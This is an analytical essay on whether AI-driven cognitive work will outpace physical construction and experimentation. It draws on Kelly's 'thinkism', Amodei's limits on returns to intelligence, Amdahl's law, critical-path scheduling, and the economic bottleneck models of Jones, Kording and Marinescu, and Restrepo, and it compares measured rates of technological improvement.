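# Physical and Cognitive Limits on the Pace of Technological Development, and What Automated Construction Would Change

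## The claim that thinking speeds up faster than building

New technology takes both thinking and physical work, in proportions that differ greatly between fields. A mathematician can prove a theorem with a computer and a few colleagues. To test a theory, a particle physicist may first need a collider, which smashes particles together at high energy and takes many years and billions of dollars to build. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes thinking cheaper and faster, but so far it does much less for pouring concrete, growing cells or licensing reactors. If that continues, fields that depend mostly on thinking should advance faster than those that depend on physical work, and robots that build things might narrow the gap.

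Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. People and machines can attempt and check problems in software and mathematics at the speed of computation.
2. Physical projects also need money, materials and calendar time.
3. Cheap cognitive work therefore leaves physical projects behind.
4. Robots that build would shrink the lag, and would speed up every field that depends on construction.

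Few people dispute that software is quick to test or that power stations need steel. It is less certain that the gap between thinking and building will therefore widen, because this assumes that extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of steel, money or time. The hope that robots will speed up construction also assumes that projects are held up by labour rather than by permits or financing.

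### Where the argument comes from

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made the sceptical case in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering people who expected a "Singularity", a point at which machines smarter than humans improve themselves so fast that they soon solve every technical problem. In one scenario he quoted, a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails its orders to laboratories, and two days later has the makings of advanced nanotechnology. Kelly objected that this confuses intelligence with work. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Somebody has to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Similarly, he argued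 that even if the best physicists became a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new without a collider.

Kelly accepted that a very capable AI would speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly. He denied only that the results would arrive at once. His argument supports the point about calendar time, but it doesn't show how far physical projects would fall behind.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up that question in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. To ask what such a system could achieve, Amodei borrows from economics and considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a field gains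 from more intelligence. The gain may be small, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit these returns.

Amodei's first limit is the *speed of the outside world*. Cells and animals live at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is the *need for data*. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. The third, *intrinsic complexity*, covers chaotic systems, in which small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. The fourth, *constraints from humans*, covers law, habit and the behaviour of governments.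 He says regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both technologies work. The fifth is *physical laws*, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

These limits can be sorted by their source. A cognitive constraint comes from the amount, quality or speed of available thinking, whether by people or machines. A physical constraint comes from materials, energy, equipment, building work or the time that a physical or biological process takes. An institutional constraint comes from permits, funding decisions, law, politics or the need for people to agree. Chaos is hard to classify this way. Forecasting a chaotic system is entirely computation, yet Amodei expects little gain there, so a field can move slowly even if it needs no building work.

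Amodei also thinks that many hard limits become less binding over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or it might help to reform the system of clinical trials. In a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that anybody could be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable, given how much more intellectual labour would go into finding ways round them. The economist Tyler Cowen, however, judged human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints to be more binding than Amodei does, and so expected slower progress, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) on his blog Marginal Revolution. If Cowen is right, robots matter less too, because construction would still need planning permits, which robots cannot grant.

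### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

A rule from computer engineering turns these disagreements into numbers. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, was arguing against computers that rely on many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in typical runs, he observed, went on data housekeeping that had to happen in sequence. Even if programmers cut that share by half or a little more, extra processors could raise output only five to seven times, however many there were. His paper contained no equation. The formula that now bears his name, Amdahl's law, is

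S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn of the dangers of superhuman AI, use a shopping trip as an example on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page headed *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. The travel stands for thinking, and the hour in the shop stands for whatever faster thinking can't speed up. A car that travels ten times faster cuts the two hours to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the trip takes 72 minutes instead of 180. In the formula, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S = 1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5. Even an infinitely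 fast car would make the whole trip only 3 times faster.

Kelly suggested that thinking may be only a small part of science. If it takes a fifth of the time, then reducing that time to zero would make science only 1.25 times faster. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A single chain of work can speed up tenfold only if the steps AI can shorten make up at least nine tenths of the time it now takes. Neither man measured that share, and the possible speed-up depends heavily on it.

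By the same arithmetic, robots would help much only if building work is the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole project. A hypothetical project needs three years of design, five of construction, and two of permits and financing, one after another. An AI that designs a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to about seven. Robots that build five times faster then cut it to about three, two of which go to permits and financing. If construction instead took two years and permits and financing took five, the same robots would save only about a year and a half.

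### Schedules, money and the number of projects

The jobs in a real project seldom all run one after another. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described a way to schedule overlapping jobs that grew out of work at the chemical company DuPont. It drew a project as a network of arrows, one for each job, to show which jobs must finish before others can start. A planner finds the project's shortest possible duration by working forward through the network, starting each job as soon as all the jobs leading into it are complete. Working backward then gives the slack, or "float", in each job. The jobs with no float make up the critical path, the chain of dependent jobs that takes the longest.

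A delay on the critical path delays the whole project by a comparable amount, while a job with float can often slip without delaying the project. The same applies to speed-ups. If detailed design takes two years and site preparation takes three years alongside it, an AI that finishes the design overnight does not make the project open any sooner. Amdahl's law would overstate the benefit because it treats all the work as one sequence.

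Kelley and Walker also treated cost and time separately. Each job has a "normal duration", at which it costs least, and a "crash duration", which is the shortest possible at any price. Managers can shorten a job from the first to the second by paying for extra workers, different equipment or longer weeks. They can't shorten it further because, for example, a site with room for five workers can't use ten. A robot crew that costs half as much as a human crew and works at the same pace would make a power station cheaper without finishing it sooner, although the lower price might persuade somebody to fund more power stations. A crew that can work faster than people ever could would reduce the crash duration itself. Neither crew would shorten institutional delays, which Kelley and Walker included in the same diagram by counting the authorization of funds as a job.

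Another distinction is between latency, which is how long one project or experiment takes, and throughput, which is how many can finish in a given period. Ten laboratories that each run a one-year experiment have ten times the throughput of one laboratory, but each result still takes a year. The standard reply to Amdahl depends on this distinction. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The sequential share of three programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. The Sandia team obtained more than 1,000. Amdahl had assumed a problem of fixed size, but the team had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. Gustafson pointed out that people who get more computing power generally use it to attempt more in the same time.

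Amodei makes a similar argument. He accepts that experiments take a minimum amount of time, but he thinks that many important discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so many could be pursued at once. He is therefore optimistic about a century of progress in ten years but very sceptical about a century in one. His argument also weakens the inference from his tenfold figure that thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time, since some of the gain would come from running more experiments in parallel. But those experiments need benches, animals and instruments. Providing them takes money and building work, so physical constraints still apply.

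Some progress can't be made in parallel. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of steps that have to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. The more of these steps there are, the less it helps to run many projects at once.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

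Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a civilization that thinks a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they reply to Kelly that the physical share of the work is not fixed. A better thinker may notice that existing observations are enough to answer the question, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests in parallel instead of one careful test, or combine several tests in one and untangle the results. It can also build tools that speed up experiments. For example, they suggest a single bacterium with the genes to make a whole set of candidate drugs, instead of a separate laboratory order for each. Sometimes it can skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. They note that engineers did this with the GPS satellites by providing for clocks both with and without Einstein's correction.

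The historical cases only partly support this claim. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and its teams mapped most of the genome in the last two years. That late acceleration does show people removing a bottleneck. But saving two years out of fifteen is a modest gain, and part of it came from building better equipment. The contrast between software and space probes is better evidence. Programmers test constantly because a test takes almost no time or money, whereas probe designers think for a long time and fit in as many experiments as they can. Thinking does replace trials in probe design, although probes remain slow and expensive.

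Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Einstein. They argue that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before the eclipse observations of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. But astronomers had spent many decades recording that orbit, which gave Einstein unexplained measurements to work from. How much thinking can achieve in a field depends on how many such measurements remain, and particle physics has few left if Amodei is right about the shortage of data.

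In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that mathematics is limited only by the speed of its researchers' thoughts, while doubling the speed of all astronomers would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He argued that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, then the researchers set the pace, whereas accelerators and big telescopes are scheduled for every minute. Since most laboratories do close, he concluded that instruments do not limit most research. This test overlooks biological processes that continue overnight, such as cells growing in an incubator, which may set the pace even in a laboratory that closes.

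Yudkowsky also thought that investment would flow to whatever was slowest. He argued that people had little reason to build faster manipulators while human brains set the pace, and that fast AI would give them one. He accepted that building new sensors and manipulators takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, but suggested that molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon if computation alone could predict protein structures. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since largely solved that problem and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This gives Kelly's view some support, though only a limited amount, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and Yudkowsky had a superintelligence in mind. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

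### What would count as evidence

If thinking speeds up faster than building, the gap between progress in software and progress in physical technology should widen as AI takes over more of the thinking, and deliveries, building work and physical waiting should fill the critical path of project schedules. A gap alone is weak evidence, since the two may have improved at different rates long before AI was useful. It would count against the claim if researchers got markedly more out of the instruments they already have, or needed fewer experiments for each new drug or material. Records of late projects could support or weaken the claim, depending on what caused the delays. If crews spend much of their time on site correcting design errors or waiting for revised drawings, better thinking could shorten what looks like a physical delay, even without robots.

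The economist Benjamin Jones's model of research includes a parameter for how poorly progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Estimates of that parameter bear directly on whether physical work holds everything else back.

The effect of robots on construction depends on whether labour is on the critical path and how much of the cost it accounts for. Robots would not bring the opening date forward if they only shortened tasks that had slack in the schedule, or if the crew still had to wait for concrete to harden. The effect would be larger if robots could also build more robots and the factories that make them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, and that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about every year. Growth that fast would greatly expand the supply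 of machines and buildings, but it would not speed up biological processes such as cell division.

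## Economic models of research with bottlenecks

Amdahl's law describes a fixed amount of work in which one part gets faster. Research is more flexible, because a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a model that allows for this. It calculates how fast a field advances per dollar spent, and how that rate changes as AI takes over more of the work. Jones offers it as a way to quantify Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence".

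### Research as a set of tasks

In the model, a research team tries to improve some outcome, Z, which may be as narrow as the efficiency of a solar cell or as broad as human longevity. This requires many tasks. A team designing a cancer drug, for example, has to identify a mutation, work out what the relevant protein does, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. People can do every task, and machines, including microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them.

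The formula for progress is

rate of progress = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

where r(j) is how much of task j the team gets done, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The constant ζ only sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress: if it is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder. The team has a fixed budget and pays the going wage for people and the going price for machines. It divides the money among the tasks so that Z improves as fast as possible.

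AI's effect on this rate depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and θ (theta), the bottleneck parameter. Theta determines which kind of average is used in the bracket. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a lot of one task can make up for very little of another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-performed task counts.

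In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones gave the example of a team that has a productivity of 1 at all its tasks and then becomes infinitely productive at half of them. The ordinary average of 1 and infinity is infinity, but the harmonic mean is only 2.

### What infinitely good machines could achieve

For small improvements, making machines 1% better at what they do speeds up progress by s percent, where s is the share of research spending that goes on machines. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones usually takes s to be one third. He notes that this is generous, since the non-labour third also pays for buildings and materials.

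Larger improvements bring less and less. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. With s = 1/3, the factor is (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25. Machines a hundred times better would already give a factor of about 2.04, so improving them further would add little.

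The 2.25-fold speedup is the product of two equal gains. When the team divides its budget optimally, each task's share of the delay equals its share of the budget. Infinitely productive machines therefore remove a third of the delay, which makes progress 1.5 times faster. They also need no time to do their job, so they cost nothing to use, and the team can move that third of its budget to the human tasks, hire 1.5 times as many people and get 1.5 times as much done. Amdahl's law, applied to a share of one third, includes only the first gain. A laboratory that couldn't find more people to hire would also get only the first gain.

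Jones's other cases follow the same pattern. With θ = −1, the maximum speed-up is 1/q², where q is the share of current spending that goes to tasks AI does not change.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Spending left untouched (q) | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
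| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18 |

The 1.44 is more realistic than the 2.25 for an AI that does no human tasks, because better AI does not make physical equipment such as centrifuges run faster. The same objection applies to the 225, which requires telescopes, accelerators and buildings to become infinitely productive along with the software. Jones points out that such multiples are even harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks. In the last row of the table, which combines two of his cases, half of the machine spending goes on physical equipment that AI does not improve, and the 225 falls to 18. Even if AI took over every human task, the limit would be 36.

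Jones defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes progress ten times faster, roughly what the industrial revolution did to economic growth. In the model this requires q to be below about 32%. Even if all machine tasks were perfected, AI would still have to take over slightly more than half of the human ones. Amodei's millions of fast geniuses in a data centre would therefore fall short of a tenfold speedup if more than half of the human research tasks could not be done on a computer. Beyond that threshold, the improvement machines need falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines need to become about a hundred times better to make progress ten times faster. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only ten times better.

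Automating more tasks does little to speed up progress, though, if the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace. In one example, Jones assumes that machines do half of all tasks but account for only a third of the spending, so they are considerably cheaper than people. If they took over all the remaining tasks with the same cost advantage, progress would be 2.25 times faster. If they instead accounted for half of the spending, they would be no cheaper than people, and automating the remaining tasks would not speed up progress at all.

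### Why mathematics and particle physics come out so differently

In pure mathematics nearly every task is cognitive, so q could become tiny. The limit would be a factor of 10,000 if the tasks beyond AI's reach made up 1% of present spending, but less than 1.6 if they made up 80%. Particle physics needs accelerators, detectors, electricity and large buildings, and Jones expects only modest acceleration there, even from a superintelligence. He expects the same in drug development because so much of the work is experimental. In the San Francisco Fed talk he distinguished work that already happens entirely on a computer, such as designing algorithms, from work that requires a "wet lab", where people handle cells and chemicals.

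Jones has not measured q for either field, so these are judgements about kinds of work, and q can change. He cites comments on the paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observed that computers hugely improved some central tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new human tasks, such as deciding what to do with far more data than anybody had before. A field could therefore automate all its present tasks and still have new ones for people to do.

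Robots enter the model in two places. Much laboratory work is manual, and the model counts it as a human task however little thought it takes. An AI that can only use a computer will not take over 90% of the human tasks in a wet lab, but one that controls capable robots might. Robots could also make equipment cheaper to build. Only the price of a machine relative to its productivity matters in the formula, so a telescope at half the cost is as good as one that does twice as much. If robots cut the cost of the remaining equipment to a quarter in the 18-fold case, the limit would rise to 44. Cheaper equipment raises the limit more when AI has already taken over more of the thinking. If AI had only perfected half the machine tasks, the same cost reduction would raise the limit from 1.44 to just under 1.8.

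### How well anyone knows theta

All of these numbers assume that θ is −1, and they are very sensitive to it. With machines at a third of spending and infinitely good at their present tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8 if θ is −2, 3.4 if it is −0.5, and about 86 if it is −0.1. If θ is zero or above, the speedup has no limit.

The value of −1 for θ comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), a study of team and individual impact in science and invention. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields from how output changed with the inputs. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But the inputs were people. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that the same analytic principles apply to machines.

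The method may well carry over, but it is less clear that the estimate of −1 does. Two chemists can partly substitute for each other in ways that a chemist and a mass spectrometer cannot, which would make the bottlenecks between thinking and equipment tighter than −1. On the other hand, a very good simulation might replace many experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and no study of human teams would have detected that. The estimate is good evidence that weak links matter in research, but it gives little indication of how many experiments a superintelligence could do without.

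Jones gives two further reasons to expect a low θ. The first is that failure at one task often ruins a whole research project, just as a rocket without an engine does not fly, however good its other parts are. When this is true, θ cannot be above zero. But the argument is equally consistent with a θ of −2, −0.1 or exactly zero, and at exactly zero, perfecting only some of the tasks would speed up progress without limit.

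The other reason is that science has already had tools that were vastly better than people. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similar margin. Yet the rate of discovery did not explode in any of the fields that used them. Jones admitted in the San Francisco Fed talk that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics. It is also hard to infer θ from this history, because a tool that does a small part of the work will have a small effect across a wide range of values of θ. If regression had taken up 5% of economists' spending, perfecting it would have made progress 1.11 times faster with θ at −1 and 1.17 times faster with θ at −0.5, and nobody could tell these apart by looking back over the history of economics.

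The model also assumes that θ stays the same however good the machines become. Researchers might reorganise their work completely once analysis was free, or run into bottlenecks that nobody notices today because other tasks are slower. The curve was fitted to ordinary differences between researchers, and no evidence yet shows that it holds when extended to infinity.

Jones suggests a better approach, which is to estimate θ for machines using the benchmarks on which developers test their AI systems. One of these, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best system managed 21% of the replication work. Researchers could deliberately vary how well each task is done and measure the effect on the overall result. To study thinking versus building, they would need a similar test in a field with physical experiments, since replicating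 machine-learning papers happens entirely on computers.

### Progress per dollar and progress per year

The model has no minimum durations. If the team's budget doubles, its rate of progress doubles at once, so running two clinical trials side by side is treated as equivalent to running one in half the time. Either way the team can complete twice as many trials per year, but only the faster trial shortens the wait for a result. When AI makes planning trials free, the team in the model spends the savings on more trials, which raises its rate of progress in the formula even though no trial ends sooner.

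A physicist who no longer has to pay for data analysis can't use the savings to run an experiment next year on a collider that will open in fifteen years. Jones's numbers may be a fair guide to the pace of progress in a field with many small, independent experiments, but in a field with one machine and a long queue, they are better read as a guide to how much science each dollar buys.

Institutional delays fit the model even less well. Jones lists obtaining approval from the US Census Bureau among the tasks of an economist who wants to use government data. In the model, this is a task like any other, and spending more on it gets more of it done. In practice, an official may take six months to grant approval however much the applicant spends.

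Jones also keeps wages and prices fixed, on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy. This assumption is reasonable if one laboratory adopts AI. If every laboratory did so at once and used the savings to hire technicians, technicians' wages would rise and the second of the two 1.5-fold gains would shrink. The results also describe only the initial jump. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for overall economic growth and for Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. When φ is below 1, the growth rate jumps when AI improves, then gradually falls as further progress gets harder.

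### Slow fields and the whole economy

Even if some fields advance enormously, the economy as a whole may not. William Baumol described the reason, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements there matter less. Spending shifts towards things that are hard to improve, and these increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

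In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones illustrated this with computers. Over fifty years, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17, while the economy's productivity has roughly tripled. A restaurant meal takes about as much cooking and serving as it did fifty years ago, and people spend far more on eating out than on computers. He also listed construction among the large, slowly improving industries, along with education and government services.

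Jones calls the combination a "double bottleneck". Within each field, the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. The fields' results then combine into the productivity of the economy, where the slow fields hold back the fast ones. If productivity rose tenfold in half the economy and not at all in the other half, the harmonic mean would rise by a factor of only 1.8. A large acceleration in mathematics and software alone would thus raise living standards much less than the same acceleration spread across energy, medicine and building.

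AI might improve some services that earlier machines did not, such as medical diagnosis, driving and legal work, as Jones points out. This is a reason for more optimism than the history of computers suggests. Even a modest acceleration would have large effects in the long run. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today. This 44% increase in the growth rate is the same as in his case of an AI that perfects half of the machine tasks and no human ones.

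### Intelligence with a fixed supply of physical production

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the idea of bottlenecks to production rather than research. They start from the robotics concept of an "effector", which is something that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence can make an excavator dig in the right place and waste less fuel, but beyond some point, more intelligence doesn't increase the amount of earth it moves.

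They divide the economy into a physical sector, with output P, and an intelligence sector, with output I. The second contains everything people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought, because somebody has to be there. Total output is

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and ρ plays the part that θ plays in Jones's model. If ρ is below zero, the two sectors are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. As I grows without end and P stays fixed, output approaches τ^(1/ρ)·P and stops there. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". If ρ is above zero, intelligence can replace physical production and there is no limit.

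The level at which output saturates depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Economists usually express ρ as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily one input replaces another. Kording and Marinescu found no direct estimate for the physical and intelligence sectors, so they borrowed the figure of 0.6 for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. The match is loose, since much factory labour is physical work such as lifting, fitting and welding. They chose the weight τ = 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages.

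With these values, and with both sectors starting at 1, output can rise at most about 11-fold. The paper also tests other elasticities between 0.5 and 0.9. The limit is 5-fold at 0.5 and about two million-fold at 0.9. Output levels off in both cases, but at two million times its present size, an economy would not seem limited by physical production in any practical sense. The model shows convincingly that returns to intelligence level off if the sectors are complements and physical production stays fixed, but it does not establish whether that happens soon.

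Kording and Marinescu point to several signs that it does. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. A survey of American workers in late 2024 found that generative AI saved about 1.4% of working time. The information technology figure is the better evidence, because it covers decades and a technology that nearly everybody came to use. The survey measured early chatbots that many people had barely tried, so its small savings do not show that a stronger tool would have little left to contribute.

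The assumption that P stays fixed rests on how slowly physical capital grows. Kording and Marinescu put the growth of American capital at 3.4% a year since 1987, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot has also become cheaper, falling from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline is slowing. They argue that everything else is practically unchanging compared with AI. Holding P fixed is a sensible simplification for the five years in which their simulations automate all intelligence tasks, but it is much less safe over several decades, particularly if AI changes how quickly people can build factories and robots.

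### When automation feeds back on itself

Jones treats the quality of the machines and the share of tasks they can do as set outside the model. But AI is a product of research, and more productive economies can spend more on research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) instead examine the case in which automation leads to further automation.

Jones's formula can illustrate how such a loop might work. If a constant share of output goes to research, the research budget grows in proportion to Z, the productivity of the whole economy. As long as people do the research, this helps little, because wages rise along with output and the bigger budget pays for about as many researchers as before. Once machines do all the research, a bigger budget buys more machines.

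In the formula, the growth rate of Z is proportional to Z^(φ−1) times the budget. If the budget grows in proportion to Z and machine prices stay the same, the growth rate becomes proportional to Z^φ. Growth then keeps accelerating if φ is above zero and slows if φ is below zero. If the research machines also improve in proportion to Z, the exponent rises to φ + 1, and growth accelerates whenever φ is above −1. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1, which is compatible with growth either accelerating or slowing.

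This loop needs machines to do every task in it. If θ is below zero and one necessary task stays with people, or with equipment that does not improve, that task takes up a growing share of the budget and the acceleration stops. An AI that rewrites its own software might improve that software very quickly. It would still need more chips, and the factories and power stations to make and run them, unless better software could keep making up for a fixed supply of hardware. The feedback argument is therefore compatible with the bottleneck argument, but it implies that a bottleneck may be temporary, because earlier progress can help remove it.

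Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can perform all economically valuable work given enough computing power, including physical work, which it does by controlling machines. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "accessory" if it can. Producing energy, housing people and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while fine dining and the arts may be accessory.

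In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only some of it, the output of those tasks would keep growing while the output of the tasks left to people stayed level, so it would be worth moving machines to the remaining tasks. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the economy grows at the same rate as its computing power. If machines also do the scientific work, the growth of computing power determines the pace of technological progress as well. Restrepo finds that this can sustain exponential growth even with a shrinking population, but that it does not produce a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite.

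His conclusion follows from his premises, but most of the dispute is about those premises. In the model, computing power grows without limit, and for physical work he reinterprets computing power as a bundle of computing and energy. People or machines have to build the data centres, power stations and robots that this bundle represents. If they take ten years to build, the economy that runs on them can't double every year.

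Restrepo therefore disagrees with Kording and Marinescu mainly about whether physical production can keep up. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, the limit on output is proportional to physical production, P. If robots doubled physical production every five years, the limit would double at the same rate, even if additional intelligence had long since stopped raising output.

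## Measured rates of improvement in software and in physical technologies

Past rates of improvement are partial evidence about whether physical technology can keep up with computing. Software has tended to improve faster than physical technology, but some physical products have improved very quickly, and there has been little progress on many software problems. The reasons for these exceptions are directly relevant to how much robots could do.

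### A century of information and energy machines

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compared progress in storing, transporting and transforming energy with progress in doing the same with information. They chose measures that apply across different devices. For example, they measured energy storage in watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar, so that the lead-acid batteries of the 1880s and the lithium batteries of 2005 could be plotted on one curve. They then fitted exponential trends to the best performance in each period.

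| Function | Information, improvement per year | Energy, improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage density | 21% | 3–4% |
| Storage per dollar | 26% | 3% |
| Transport | 19% | 13% |
| Transport per dollar | 19% | 4% |
| Transformation | 37% | 5% |
| Transformation per dollar | 31% | 6% |

At 37% a year, performance doubles about every two years. At 5% it takes about fourteen.

Information technology improved faster in every row, but the devices behind those figures include telegraph cables, magnetic tape, mechanical calculators and chips, all of which people had to build. The comparison covers two kinds of machine, so it is weak evidence about how thinking compares with building. It also ends in 2005, long before AI could have caused the gap.

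Koh and Magee suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that physical law makes every engine lose some energy, whereas Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a message can travel without any loss of information. Steam power turned less than 1% of its fuel's energy into work in 1700 and about 40% by 2000, so its efficiency can improve at most another 2.5-fold before reaching 100%. The second is that information devices divide more easily into parts that engineers can improve separately. Koh and Magee reject the idea that energy technology is just older and has no room left to improve, because most of its trends showed no sign of levelling off.

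A technology can also improve quickly and still perform poorly. The energy capacitors store per litre rose by about 21% a year, compared with 4% for batteries, but the best batteries stored about a hundred times more.

### Falling costs across 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies in chemistry, genomics, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods and food. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 44% for hard drives, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar modules, 4% for Danish wind turbines and 2% for aluminium (converted from the paper's logarithmic rates).

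The sample contains no software, yet the fastest technology in it improved dozens of times faster than the slowest. DNA sequencing, which needs chemicals, instruments and biological samples, got cheaper faster than any of the computer hardware. These cases are evidence against the view that all physical technology improves slowly.

The sample probably overstates how fast physical technologies improve. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, then dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. People also keep better records of things that change. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding data on energy technologies than on information technologies, and thought slow progress was a natural explanation. But measuring only cost understates progress when quality improves. For example, a television that costs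 the same as last year's but has a better picture counts as no progress.

Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by modeling each technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, μ, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested the model by using the data available at past dates to forecast later costs, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts. Long-run trends are therefore useful for forecasting, although changes in individual years are much less so.

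Price shocks are large enough to make an effect of AI hard to detect. For solar modules, the drift is about −0.10 a year and the standard deviation of the shocks is about 0.15. Over n years, the average shock has a standard deviation of 0.15/√n, which falls to half the size of the drift after nine years. If AI doubled the rate at which solar modules get cheaper, it would therefore take roughly a decade of price data to distinguish the change from chance.

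### How fast software itself improves

Hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over decades. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate rates of improvement instead. Singh and colleagues sorted about five million American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and calculated how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on a path that links other patents. Technologies with central patents tend to improve quickly. They fitted this relationship to 30 technologies with measured rates and used it to estimate rates for the rest.

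More than 60% of the 1,757 technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 improve faster than the study's 36.5% figure for computer chips. All of the fastest 20 involve software. The slowest are mostly simple mechanical things such as handles, hammocks and towing hitches. Among the large fields, the estimated annual rates are 5.6% for enzyme reactions, 6.5% for oil and gas drilling, 7.1% for one large class of pharmaceuticals and 14% for internal combustion engines. The estimate for software that controls such engines is 176%.

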